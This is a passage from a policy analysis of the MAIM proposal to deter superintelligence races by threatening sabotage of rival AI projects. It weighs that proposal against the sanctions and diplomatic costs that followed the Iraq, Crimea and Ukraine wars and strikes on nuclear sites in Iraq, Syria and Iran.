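Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat depends on a line that the threatening state can monitor, and it cannot monitor that line without the inspections. Inspections would also be hard to accept. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets.

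Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line need not be precise to deter. They point out that laws routinely use words such as "reasonable", and people still obey them. Governments could explain their concerns to each other as the technology developed, and if all else failed, early, mild sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. They concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs "plausibly would drive states toward early or miscalculated escalation", but again attribute this to the race rather than to MAIM.

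This is a plausible account of how two governments might deter each other, but it is less helpful for dealing with other countries. A president can leave Beijing unsure where the line is, but to justify a strike to Indonesia or Germany he would have to say where it was and show that China had crossed it.

### Attacks that have to be repeated

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one attack would be enough, because the victim could rebuild its data centres or train its models elsewhere. A state that wanted to hold a rival back for years would have to keep attacking, and would face the diplomatic consequences each time. Mazarr finds the whole threat hard to believe because, in his view, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

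Abecassis expects covert sabotage to slow a project without stopping it, since developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version. In tabletop exercises he has seen about the race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly in a fairly stable pattern. He had not yet come across a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even bombing halted the work. He admits that the sample is small and that players risk nothing by taking chances. Still, the games partly support both views, since sabotage proved tolerable, as MAIM's proponents expect, but did not stop either project.

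The cumulative risk of disaster also grows with each attack. Suppose each attack sets the rival back six months and the attacker wants a three-year delay, which would take six attacks. If each carried an independent 5 per cent risk of general war, the chance of at least one such war would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. These figures are invented and probably too favourable to the attacker. The rival would protect its facilities better after the first attack, so later ones would cause shorter delays. Foreign governments that had excused one strike as a desperate exception would find it hard to excuse repeated strikes.

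MAIM's proponents expect the threat alone to make most attacks unnecessary, but Rehman and colleagues doubt it. A state that gives in is certain to lose its AI project, while one that defies the threat loses it only if an attack comes and succeeds. They regard the two losses as essentially equal, so the threatened state may as well carry on. The argument works better for covert sabotage than for bombing, which would also destroy buildings and perhaps kill people. A state that stops voluntarily can also ask its rival to stop, and Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange.

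Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be worthwhile even if it never stops the rival, because it makes the rival spend money on protection and steers it away from the riskiest kinds of research. If the rival ignores every warning and fortifies its sites, it will have shown its intentions, and other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps". This answers the objection that sabotage would be pointless, but it does not show that a state could bear the consequences of repeated attacks, and the next steps would presumably be harsher.

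Fortified sites may not reveal much about intentions either. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient to deter war. Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend dispersed and well-protected data centres, so that leaders elsewhere are less tempted to attack. A rival that believed in MAIM could mistake a government following this advice out of caution for one seeking dominance. Mazarr suggests combining resilience with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI, though he admits that neither trusts the other enough for promises alone to suffice.

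### Allies and the reaction in Beijing

Wildeford and Delaney do not discuss allies directly, but their remarks on international norms bear on what allies would do. They write that governments regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as "beyond the pale". Delaney, like Stokes, thinks governments already treat cyberattacks as normal. An ally might therefore overlook a cyberattack but refuse to be associated with a missile strike.

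Allies would also have to consider the risks to themselves. Under a 1960 exchange of notes with Japan, the United States must consult the Japanese government before launching combat operations from bases there, except to defend Japan. If Japan agreed to a strike on China from those bases, it would risk retaliation on its own territory and damage to its trade with a very large customer.

US allies have split over American strikes before. In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya in response to a terrorist attack in West Berlin. Britain let American bombers take off from its bases, but France and Spain refused to let them fly over their territory, so the aircraft had to take a longer route. A preventive strike on China would be much harder for an ally to support, because China has nuclear weapons and the strike would not be a response to an attack.

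Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply here is that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that once governments understood what superintelligence could do, a state would have little difficulty justifying an effort to stop it. Even a state's friends would be alarmed if it let AI design its own successors, because they too would suffer if it lost control of those systems.

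One weakness of the nuclear comparison is that governments came to accept nuclear deterrence after the world had seen what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A preventive strike on an AI project would have to come before any comparable demonstration, when allies had only forecasts to go on. A serious AI accident might change their minds sooner. Allies could also reasonably ask why the United States was bombing China for automating AI research when its own companies planned to do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, to show that companies intend to automate their research.

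The Chinese press has given some indication of how Beijing might present a strike. After CNAS published Stokes's study, Global Times portrayed it as close to official thinking. The newspaper noted that Stokes had worked in the White House and that Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, had later coordinated White House policy on the Indo-Pacific. It suggested that people with such ideas could bring them back into government. It also linked the study to American pressure on Chinese technology, which it said had slipped "from a contest over rules into fantasies of force". The commentary did not consider whether a Chinese AGI might endanger anyone. It said that because both countries have nuclear weapons, the meaning of such strikes "needs no elaboration", and it called for open international cooperation on AI.

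Global Times's argument is more useful evidence than its tone. Many governments already dislike American limits on the sale of advanced chips, and Beijing could tell them that a strike was the same policy pursued by military force. Beijing's account, that a great power had attacked a competitor, would be simpler than the striker's, which would depend on a complicated forecast about superintelligence.

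### Where the two views part on the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of nuclear war a government may run to avoid being dominated. Much of the rest depends on questions of fact:

- Could a small lead in AI become lasting dominance within months, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, or will the gains come unevenly over years, as Mazarr expects?
- Could an intelligence agency recognise the approach of fully automated AI research early enough to act, and could its government prove the danger to others without exposing its sources?
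- How long would an attack delay the rival, and how much less would the next one achieve?
- Would a nuclear-armed victim limit its response to sabotage, and would it show the same restraint after a bombing?
- Would allies and neutral governments come to see the race for superintelligence as a threat before anyone attacked, or only after an accident had persuaded them?

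## What Iraq, Crimea and Ukraine cost the states that used force

Whether other governments would punish a preventive strike depends partly on how they have treated earlier attackers. The wars in Iraq, Crimea and Ukraine offer good evidence because most governments or most international lawyers thought the attacker had broken the UN Charter, and economists and political scientists measured what happened afterwards.

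In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq with help from Britain, Australia and a few others, overthrew Saddam Hussein's government and occupied the country. The main US public justification was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which makes this the closest of the three cases to a preventive strike. Inspectors never found the weapons. In February and March 2014 Russian troops took over Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula on the Black Sea, with very little fighting, and Moscow annexed it. On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine, and the war was still going on in late 2026.

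Iraq, Crimea and Ukraine were attempts to seize land or replace a government, so none closely resembles a raid on a data centre. But the attackers faced very different international consequences, and the reasons are relevant to what would follow a raid.

### Condemnation and sanctions

The UN General Assembly can condemn a war but cannot force states to act. On 27 March 2014 it voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to declare Russia's referendum in Crimea invalid. On 2 March 2022 it voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. The Assembly never voted on the invasion of Iraq. Washington had failed to win the Security Council's explicit approval for that war, yet in May 2003 the Council voted 14 to 0, with Syria absent, to lift trade sanctions on Iraq and recognise the United States and Britain as occupying powers.

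Far fewer governments imposed sanctions on Russia than voted against it. Crozet and Hinz (2017), in *Friendly fire*, count 37 countries that imposed sanctions after the seizure of Crimea, though they produced about 55 per cent of world output. Brazil voted against Russia in 2022 but imposed no sanctions.

In March 2014, Western governments banned some Russian and Ukrainian officials from travelling and froze their assets, and they sanctioned more people over the following weeks. In July, after a Malaysian airliner was shot down over eastern Ukraine, they went much further. They restricted sales of military goods and specialised oil equipment, and stopped five large Russian financial institutions from raising money in European and American markets. Russia responded in August by banning many food imports from the countries that had sanctioned it.

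Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half of the total. Over the next few years they banned exports of goods that had made up 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports by value, according to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025). By mid-2025 more than 24,000 Russian people and companies were on sanctions lists, according to a study by the Gaidar Institute in Moscow, cited in Radio Moldova's *Russia's economy hit*.

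No government sanctioned the United States over Iraq. Washington itself seized about $1.7 billion of Iraqi state money held in American banks.

### American trade with France after 2003

Even without sanctions, the invasion of Iraq could have hurt American business if foreigners had turned against the United States. Researchers have studied France most closely, because it led the opposition to the war among American allies, and they have reached different conclusions.

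Michaels and Zhi (2010) estimate in *Freedom fries* that the quarrel over Iraq reduced trade between the United States and France by about 9 per cent. They compared the change in American trade with France after 2002 with the change in American trade with other rich countries, especially those that also used the euro, and attributed the difference to the quarrel. To avoid mistaking a change in American tastes for a change in attitudes to France, they looked at France's share of trade within narrow groups of products. They found a drop of about 8 per cent even in the inputs that firms buy for their own production, where sentiment should matter least.

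The size of the effect on trade between the United States and France is uncertain. *Freedom Fries* (Michaels and Zhi, 2007) put the loss at about 15 per cent of American imports from France and 8 per cent of exports to it. After refining their method, Michaels and Zhi lowered the estimate in a 2008 revision to 10 to 12 per cent of trade as a whole.

The study also measured, in large part, what happened when people in the attacking country punished a critic. The share of Americans with a favourable view of France fell from 83 per cent in February 2002 to 35 per cent in March 2003. The share of French people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 63 to 43 per cent over roughly the same period, but opinion of the United States also fell in Germany, Spain and Britain, so Michaels and Zhi think the change in American opinion did more to set France apart. By the 2007 estimates, France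 lost a larger share of its trade, about 0.4 to 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 per cent for the United States. A government deciding whether to condemn an American strike might expect a similar loss.

Davis and Meunier, in *Business as Usual?*, found no clear damage. They used a gravity model, the standard tool for this kind of question, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the distance between them. In simplified form:

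ln(trade) = a + b × ln(GDP₁ × GDP₂) − c × ln(distance) + d × (political tension) + other factors

If political tension reduces trade, d will be clearly below zero after controlling for the other factors in the equation.

They measured tension in two ways. The first test covered American trade with 152 countries from 1990 to 2004. For it, they weighted hostile events in a computer-coded record of Reuters news reports, with a military attack at 10 and a formal protest at 2.4. The US-French score averaged 35 per quarter and reached 124 in early 2003. Across all the countries, higher scores brought no reliable fall in American trade or investment. The second test singled out the period from the last quarter of 2002 to the end of 2003. American exports to France were about 5 per cent lower than the model predicted, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Exports to Britain, the main ally in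 the invasion, were about 11 per cent lower.

Davis and Meunier explain this by sunk costs. A firm that has spent years finding a supplier or building a factory abroad will not give up that investment over a diplomatic quarrel. They found the same pattern between Japan and China from 2001 to 2006, when the Japanese prime minister's visits to a shrine that honours war criminals among the war dead caused riots and calls for boycotts. China's share of Japan's foreign investment doubled over those years.

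The two studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. Davis and Meunier looked for an effect during the quarrel, while Michaels and Zhi followed trade until 2005. If firms switch suppliers slowly, much of the damage would have come after Davis and Meunier's period ended. The British figure also casts doubt on Davis and Meunier's model. Friendship with Britain is not a plausible reason for American exports to fall by 11 per cent, so the model must have missed something about as large as the effect they were looking for. Michaels and Zhi could have mistaken some other French difficulty for the effect of the quarrel, though they found that France's trade with other rich countries kept growing. A fair estimate seems to be a loss of up to a tenth of trade with the most hostile ally.

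Evidence on consumer boycotts is just as mixed. *French Wine and the US Boycott of 2003* covers nearly 4,700 brands and finds no boycott. Sales dip every year after the Christmas season, when the supposed boycott began, and French wine was already in decline. But Kelly (2015), in *Study tracks U.S. boycott of French-sounding products during 2003 Iraq war*, describes University of Virginia research that did find a boycott, some of it probably misdirected, since many shoppers mistook American products such as Grey Poupon mustard for French ones. In Europe, where any boycott would have targeted the attacker, Davis and Meunier cite figures showing that Coca-Cola, Pepsi, McDonald's and Nike increased revenue by an average of 44 per cent between 2000–2001 and 2003–2004, against 24 per cent for three European competitors.

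### Foreign opinion and help with the war

The United States lost more in military help than in trade. Goldsmith and Horiuchi (2012), in *In Search of Soft Power*, tested whether foreign opinion of American policy affected what governments did for Washington in 2003. They measured opinion with polls from 58 countries that asked whether American foreign policy had a good or bad effect on the respondent's country, subtracting the negative share from the positive. They then looked at whether each government sent troops to Iraq, whether it signed an agreement shielding Americans from the International Criminal Court, and how often it voted with Washington on UN resolutions that the United States considered important.

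The results depended on how closely the public followed the issue. The comparison below is between a country with unusually hostile public opinion (41 points net negative) and one with unusually friendly opinion (12 points net positive), with alliances, aid, trade and other influences held at their averages.

| Decision in 2003 | Hostile opinion | Friendly opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sending troops to Iraq | 0.2% | 64.1% |
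| Chance of an agreement on the criminal court taking effect | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Important UN votes cast with the United States | 47.5% | 55.8% |

The figures for troops probably exaggerate the effect of hostile opinion, because they come from a model with a dozen explanatory variables and only 58 countries. The effect is smaller in a simple split, where 21 per cent of the countries in the more hostile half sent troops, against 55 per cent in the friendlier half. Spain, the Netherlands and South Korea all sent troops despite very negative opinion. One of the polls also took place after the invasion, when some governments had already decided, although Goldsmith and Horiuchi report that several further tests supported their result.

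Turkey shows how much public opinion could matter. Its leaders were willing to let the American army open a northern front from Turkish territory and expected about $26 billion in financial support. But 66 per cent of Turks thought American policy harmed their country, and members of parliament received hundreds of text messages a day telling them to vote no. Parliament refused on 1 March 2003, and the Americans had to send an entire division by sea to Kuwait instead. Bulgarians were mostly neutral, and their parliament approved participation by 165 votes to none. Canada, where opinion was 31 points net negative, stayed out of the war, while Britain and Australia, at 12 and 20 points net negative, joined it.

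Foreign opinion also made ordinary diplomacy harder. In another study, summarised by the political science blog Good Authority, Goldsmith and Horiuchi used polls from 61 countries and found that visits by senior American officials at first improved foreign views of American policy. The effect weakened once the Iraq war began, and later visits may even have done harm.

The lack of support also cost the United States money. Congress appropriated roughly $800 billion for the Iraq war over the decade after the invasion, and allies contributed comparatively little.

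### Russian trade after Crimea

Russia's losses after 2014 were larger in relation to its economy. In the published version of *Friendly fire*, Crozet and Hinz (2020) estimate that by the end of 2015 Russia had lost $53 billion in exports, or 7.4 per cent of what it would otherwise have sold. The sanctioning countries lost $42 billion, or 0.3 per cent of their exports, so Russia's proportional loss was about 25 times as large.

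Crozet and Hinz also used a gravity model, and then worked out how much each country would have exported without the conflict. The model compares the change in Russia's trade with sanctioning countries to the change in its trade with others, so a general fall in the value of Russian exports should not count as an effect of the dispute. This matters because the price of oil, Russia's main export, more than halved in the same period. The model separates the effect of oil prices from that of the dispute imperfectly, since oil and gas made up a large part of what Russia sold to Europe. The estimate also changed with revision. The 2017 version put the total loss at $114 billion, with Russia bearing 61 per cent of it, or about $70 billion.

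In the 2017 version of their paper, Crozet and Hinz attributed only 9 per cent of the Western losses to Russia's food ban. Most of the rest came from products that no one had banned. French customs records showed that the goods hit hardest were those that relied on trade finance, the bank loans and guarantees that let an exporter ship goods before being paid. Crozet and Hinz found little sign that Russian customers had turned against French products. Exporters had come to see Russia as a risky place to do business, and they mostly did not make up the lost sales elsewhere.

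*Making sanctions bite*, a VoxEU column on other research into the same episode, describes the Western trade restrictions as deliberately narrow. It suggests that governments concentrated on individuals and particular firms to limit the harm to their own economies. Russia's food ban was broad enough to show up clearly in trade data. Together with Crozet and Hinz's findings, this suggests that even cautious sanctions can do considerable damage once banks become nervous, and that some of it falls on the countries imposing them.

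### Russia since 2022

The 2022 sanctions on Russia were much less cautious. Egorov and colleagues compared Russian imports of banned goods with imports of goods that remained legal, and found that the banned imports fell by 55 per cent. They counted each product separately for each country it came from, so a German machine that Russia replaced with a Chinese one appears as a loss. The banned goods made up 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports, so an even fall across them would have removed about a fifth of all imports before any replacement.

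The replacements often cost more. SAB (2026), a Latvian intelligence service, says Russia has spent about $130 billion extra on sanctioned Western goods since the invasion, or $32.5 billion a year, excluding goods it could not replace. Between 2021 and 2025, Russian exports of iron ore fell by 40 per cent and exports of iron and steel by 20 per cent. Latvia borders Russia and strongly supports sanctions, so it has reason to stress their success, but SAB says it draws on estimates by Russian institutions.

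By official figures, Russia's economy shrank slightly in 2022 and grew by about 4 per cent in each of the next two years, helped by enormous war spending. Russia also kept exporting oil, because the sanctioning governments took almost a year to reduce their purchases and China and India bought more. But a country's economy can grow during a war and still be much smaller than it would have been in peace.

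In *Long-Run Consequences of Sanctions on Russia*, Baqaee and Malmberg (2025) use an economic model to estimate that sanctions will eventually reduce Russian consumption by 8.5 per cent, 1.4 times the loss they would have found if they had ignored investment. The loss grows over time in the model, probably because a country cut off from cheap foreign goods also builds fewer factories. Consumption in Eastern Europe falls by 2 per cent, and Western countries lose little. These forecasts assume the sanctions last, and the size of the losses depends on how easily Russia can replace one supplier with another.

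Simola (2026), of the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, is more cautious in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*. She finds that sanctions have limited the money and technology available for the war, but says they could be tighter and will not be enough without continued aid to Ukraine. The lesson for a government considering an attack is that sanctions can take a large share of a country's wealth over many years without forcing it to stop.

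### The three cases compared

| Measure | Iraq, 2003 | Crimea, 2014 | Ukraine, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly vote | None on the invasion | 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions | 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions |
| Sanctions on the attacker | None | 37 countries, with narrow limits on trade and finance | Bans on goods worth 36% of pre-war imports, and over 24,000 people and firms listed |
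| Attacker's frozen assets | None | Those of listed people and institutions | About $300 billion of central bank reserves |
| Lost help and partners | Turkey refused a northern front, and Canada stayed out | Exclusion from the G8, and France cancelled two warships | Finland and Sweden joined NATO, and Kazakhstan refused to recognise Russia's client states in Ukraine |
| Foreign opinion | Favourable views of the US in France fell from 63% to 43% | Unfavourable views of Russia in the US rose from 43% to 72% | Median of 85% unfavourable in 18 mostly rich countries |
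| Trade and investment | US-French trade down by somewhere between nothing and 9%, while American investment in France rose | Exports $53 billion below expectation by the end of 2015, and big banks shut out of Western markets | Imports of banned goods down 55%, and many Western companies left |

The opinion figures come from Pew Research Center surveys and are not strictly comparable, since Pew asked in different countries each time. The 2022 figure also leaves out most of the world's population. In India, which Pew surveyed in 2023, most people had a favourable view of Russia. The trade figures also measure different things. A country's lost income can be smaller than its lost exports, because it can sell some of the goods at home or move its workers into other industries.

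### Why the attackers fared so differently

The attacker's economic importance probably explains most of the contrast between the United States and Russia. In 2003 the United States produced nearly 30 per cent of world output and issued the currency used in most international trade. Russia produced less than 3 per cent of world output in 2014 and about 2 per cent in 2021. European governments that cut off trade with Russia would lose a small customer, but cutting off trade with the United States would have caused a recession at home. Even with Russia, Europeans were slow to give up the oil and gas they most needed.

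The size and length of the war matter too. Russia seized Ukrainian land in both 2014 and 2022, and its economic weight had changed little in between, but the international response was far harsher the second time. In 2014 Russia took one peninsula in weeks, whereas in 2022 it sent an army towards a European capital, and people across Europe wondered whether their countries might be next. The response may also have been harsher because this was a second offence. The Iraq war was long and bloody as well, yet it brought no sanctions, so a large war seems to lead to heavy punishment only where other countries can impose it without great harm to themselves. The Iraq war did wear down American partners. Spain, for example, withdrew its troops in 2004 after a change of government.

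A government that seizes territory cannot easily wait for foreign anger to fade, because other governments can keep demanding the land back. The United States handed formal sovereignty back to Iraqis in 2004 and withdrew its troops in 2011. The European Union has renewed its Crimea sanctions every year because Russia still holds Crimea.

The states attacked also differed. Saddam Hussein had invaded two neighbours and used chemical weapons, and Iraq had been under UN sanctions since 1990, so few governments wanted to be seen defending him. Ukraine had an elected government that repeatedly asked other countries for help.

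### How much of the cost came from breaking the law

The studies cannot show how much other governments penalized the attackers for illegality itself. Measuring that would require comparing lawful and unlawful attacks that were otherwise alike. Most specialists consider all three wars unlawful, and Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, said so publicly about Iraq in 2004. The trade studies also measured other things. Michaels and Zhi studied attitudes towards France, which had attacked nobody, and Davis and Meunier studied political tension of every kind. Crozet and Hinz estimated the total effect of a conflict, without separating sanctions, fear of war and disapproval.

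Breaking the law has not been enough by itself to bring economic punishment. Russia unlawfully annexed Crimea in March 2014, but the serious sanctions came only in July, as the fighting in eastern Ukraine spread. In 1983 the United States invaded Grenada, overthrew its government after a few days of fighting, and took no land. The General Assembly deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9, more than voted against Russia over Crimea, but no country imposed significant sanctions.

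Acting lawfully may still bring a state considerable support, since other governments paid for most of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved, but little of the 2003 war. But the 1991 war followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and the Gulf oil states feared for their own security, so they might have paid even without a resolution.

### From these wars to a raid on AI facilities

A single raid on an AI facility would last hours and take no land. With no occupation to end, other governments might find it hard to set conditions for lifting any sanctions, though they could ask for compensation or a promise not to strike again. The costs to the attacker should therefore not last as long as Russia's, and they might be smaller. A state that had to keep striking could not count on this.

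The attacker's economic size should matter in much the same way. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and China about a sixth, so many governments would hesitate to sanction either. China would be more exposed to a reserve freeze like the one imposed on Russia in 2022, because it holds more than $3 trillion in foreign exchange reserves, much of it in assets that Western governments could freeze. The United States does not depend on foreign reserves in the same way.

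The target's place in the economy is where these cases carry over least. Iraq in 2003 was poor, isolated and already under sanctions, so its trading partners lost little when the United States invaded. In all three cases the attacker was much stronger than its target, which could do little to the attacker's trade. China and the United States could each do great damage to the other's trade. In 2024 they exchanged about $580 billion worth of goods. If attitudes alone reduced that by 9 per cent, as Michaels and Zhi estimate for France, the loss would be about $52 billion a year, even without government restrictions. Tariffs have since reduced the trade, so the loss would now be smaller.

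Beijing would almost certainly impose restrictions. Davis and Meunier's reassuring result for Japan and China depended on both governments keeping politics out of business, and a Chinese minister warned protesters not to harm the economy. China has since used trade to punish Norway, South Korea and Australia for much smaller offences than a bombing. Crozet and Hinz also cite research finding that countries whose leaders met the Dalai Lama traded less with China the following year.

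A raid might also need few foreign troops, so the loss of a Turkish front in the Iraq war has no exact equivalent. But the American effort to slow China's AI by peaceful means relies on the Netherlands and Japan, which restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. Goldsmith and Horiuchi found that hostile public opinion strongly affected cooperation on the one issue the public was watching and barely affected it on issues the public ignored. Few Dutch or Japanese voters think about chip machines now. Many more would after an American strike on a Chinese fab or data centre, and governments that had quietly cooperated for years might have to defend that cooperation in an election.

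## Strikes on nuclear sites and whether success lowers the cost

A raid on a data centre would resemble the bombing of a reactor more than the invasion of Iraq or Ukraine. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026. These attacks are the best available evidence on whether other governments punish a short raid less than a war, and whether they forgive an attack that works.

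### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor just outside Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said Iraq would have used the reactor to make bombs, and that attacking it after it started up could have spread radioactive material over the city.

Twelve days later, the UN Security Council condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter in *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The resolution noted that Iraq had accepted international inspections and that Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors and affirmed Iraq's right to "appropriate redress". All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour, according to the Council's voting record.

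But the resolution contained no sanctions. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the UN, had negotiated its wording with Iraq's foreign minister to keep them out. The United States also delayed a delivery of F-16 fighters to Israel until August. In 1982, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation to their annual conference. The Americans walked out and withheld their contributions until the agency confirmed early the next year that Israel was still a member. Israel never paid Iraq compensation.

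Opinions of the raid improved in Washington after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, gave the former commander of Israel's air force a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor, with a note thanking him for making the American war against Iraq easier. On this view, the raid had kept a nuclear bomb out of Saddam Hussein's hands for ten years.

Scholars have judged the raid less favourably. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, concluded in 2011 that Osirak was poorly suited to making bombs and that the raid prompted Saddam to begin a determined secret weapons programme. By 1990 the programme employed thousands of people, and inspectors who uncovered it after the 1991 war thought Iraq might have been only a few years from a weapon. Estimates of the raid's effect therefore range from delaying an Iraqi bomb by a decade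 to bringing it closer.

Whichever view is right, success did not reduce the penalties Israel faced in 1981 for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, because nobody could yet tell whether the raid had succeeded. Opinions of the raid changed only after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, for unrelated reasons. The penalties had ended by the time Dick Cheney thanked Israel in 1991.

### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria. American intelligence officials said in April 2008 that it had contained a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help.

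Almost no government protested Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria. North Korea condemned the attack, Arab governments said very little, and the Security Council took no action. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace but denied having a reactor, then cleared the site and put up another building. Israel did not officially admit the raid until March 2018. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, criticised Israel for bombing before his inspectors could look and the United States for not sharing its evidence sooner. The agency did not announce until 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

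Israel faced almost no international consequences for its 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor, and Syria is not known to have tried to build another. Syria's civil war began in 2011, and in 2014 the militant group Islamic State overran much of the area around the site. Israeli officials have cited this as proof that the raid was wise.

The timing suggests that secrecy, rather than the raid's success, kept foreign governments silent. They were silent from the first days, when few of them knew what Israel had hit, and they had little to respond to because neither Israel nor Syria wanted to discuss the building. The owner of a bombed commercial data centre would be unlikely to deny that it had existed, so foreign governments would probably have more to respond to.

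### Iran, June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. It attacked nuclear sites, missile launchers and military commanders, and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. On 21 June the United States bombed the uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Davenport (2025) notes in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* that neither government presented intelligence showing that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

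President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. In a leaked report, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was far less confident, as Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Most of the estimates below come from Davenport. The last comes from *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by Arab News and based on unnamed sources.

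| Who made the estimate | When | Effect on Iran's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Late June 2025 | Set back by "maybe a few months" |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | Ability to build weapons set back "by many years" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 29 June 2025 | Enrichment could resume in a "matter of months" |
| Pentagon | 2 July 2025 | Set back by "one to two years" |
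| US intelligence agencies | After the June strikes | Time needed to build a bomb rose from 3–6 months to 9–12 months |

Some of these people were answering different questions. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates the time Iran would need to rebuild its programme from the time it would need to make one weapon. Iran could take years to replace its enrichment plants and still use uranium it had already enriched to make a bomb within a year.

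The result also depends heavily on what survived. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* estimates breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, in two cases. If Iran kept its whole stock of highly enriched uranium and had spare centrifuges to enrich it further, breakout might take one to three months. If the strikes had destroyed or buried the stock, it might take at least six to twelve months. Nobody outside Iran could establish which case was true. The analysis also suggests that Israeli agencies relied more on human sources and expected Iran to move to new sites, while US agencies relied more on satellite and seismic data and expected Iran to repair the old ones.

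If the last estimate in the table is right, the strikes set back Iran's ability to build a nuclear weapon by three to nine months. American agencies did not think Iran had decided to build one, however. An AI developer normally works as fast as it can, so the same loss of capability would delay its work immediately.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said there was "no legality" in the American strikes, although he shared their aim, and Grossi condemned the attacks. No government imposed sanctions on the United States or Israel over them. The UN did restore its old sanctions on Iran, the target, in September, after a complaint by Britain, France and Germany. Iran gave warning before it fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and the fighting lasted 12 days.

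The loss of information lasted longer. Iran's parliament passed a law halting cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. The agency also could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) gives the loss of access as one reason the legal position had become riskier by September.

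The strikes also damaged American credibility in negotiations. Israel attacked shortly before a sixth round of talks between Washington and Tehran, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the United States had "betrayed diplomacy mid-negotiation". Iran's experience is also discouraging for MAIM's advocates, who hope to win inspections through threats, because the attacks ended most existing inspections.

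### Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel again attacked Iran during negotiations. Israel called the attack pre-emptive. The Arms Control Association's *Illegal U.S.-Israel Attacks Not Justifiable on Nonproliferation Grounds* (2026), a statement by a Washington advocacy group, denies that Iran posed any imminent nuclear threat. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump spoke openly of changing the government. The war had other aims besides nuclear ones, so it is a poor model for a limited raid but a useful contrast with the strikes eight months earlier.

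The second war seems not to have delayed an Iranian bomb. American forces mostly attacked conventional military targets, though Israel hit several nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing facility. By May, according to sources in Arab News, American intelligence still thought Iran needed nine months to a year to build a bomb. David Albright, a former UN inspector, thinks the killing of scientists has made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. The Jerusalem Post argues that both wars were clearly worthwhile for Israel, but its evidence on the nuclear programme comes from the 2025 strikes, after which it says Iran went from months away from a weapon to one or two years away.

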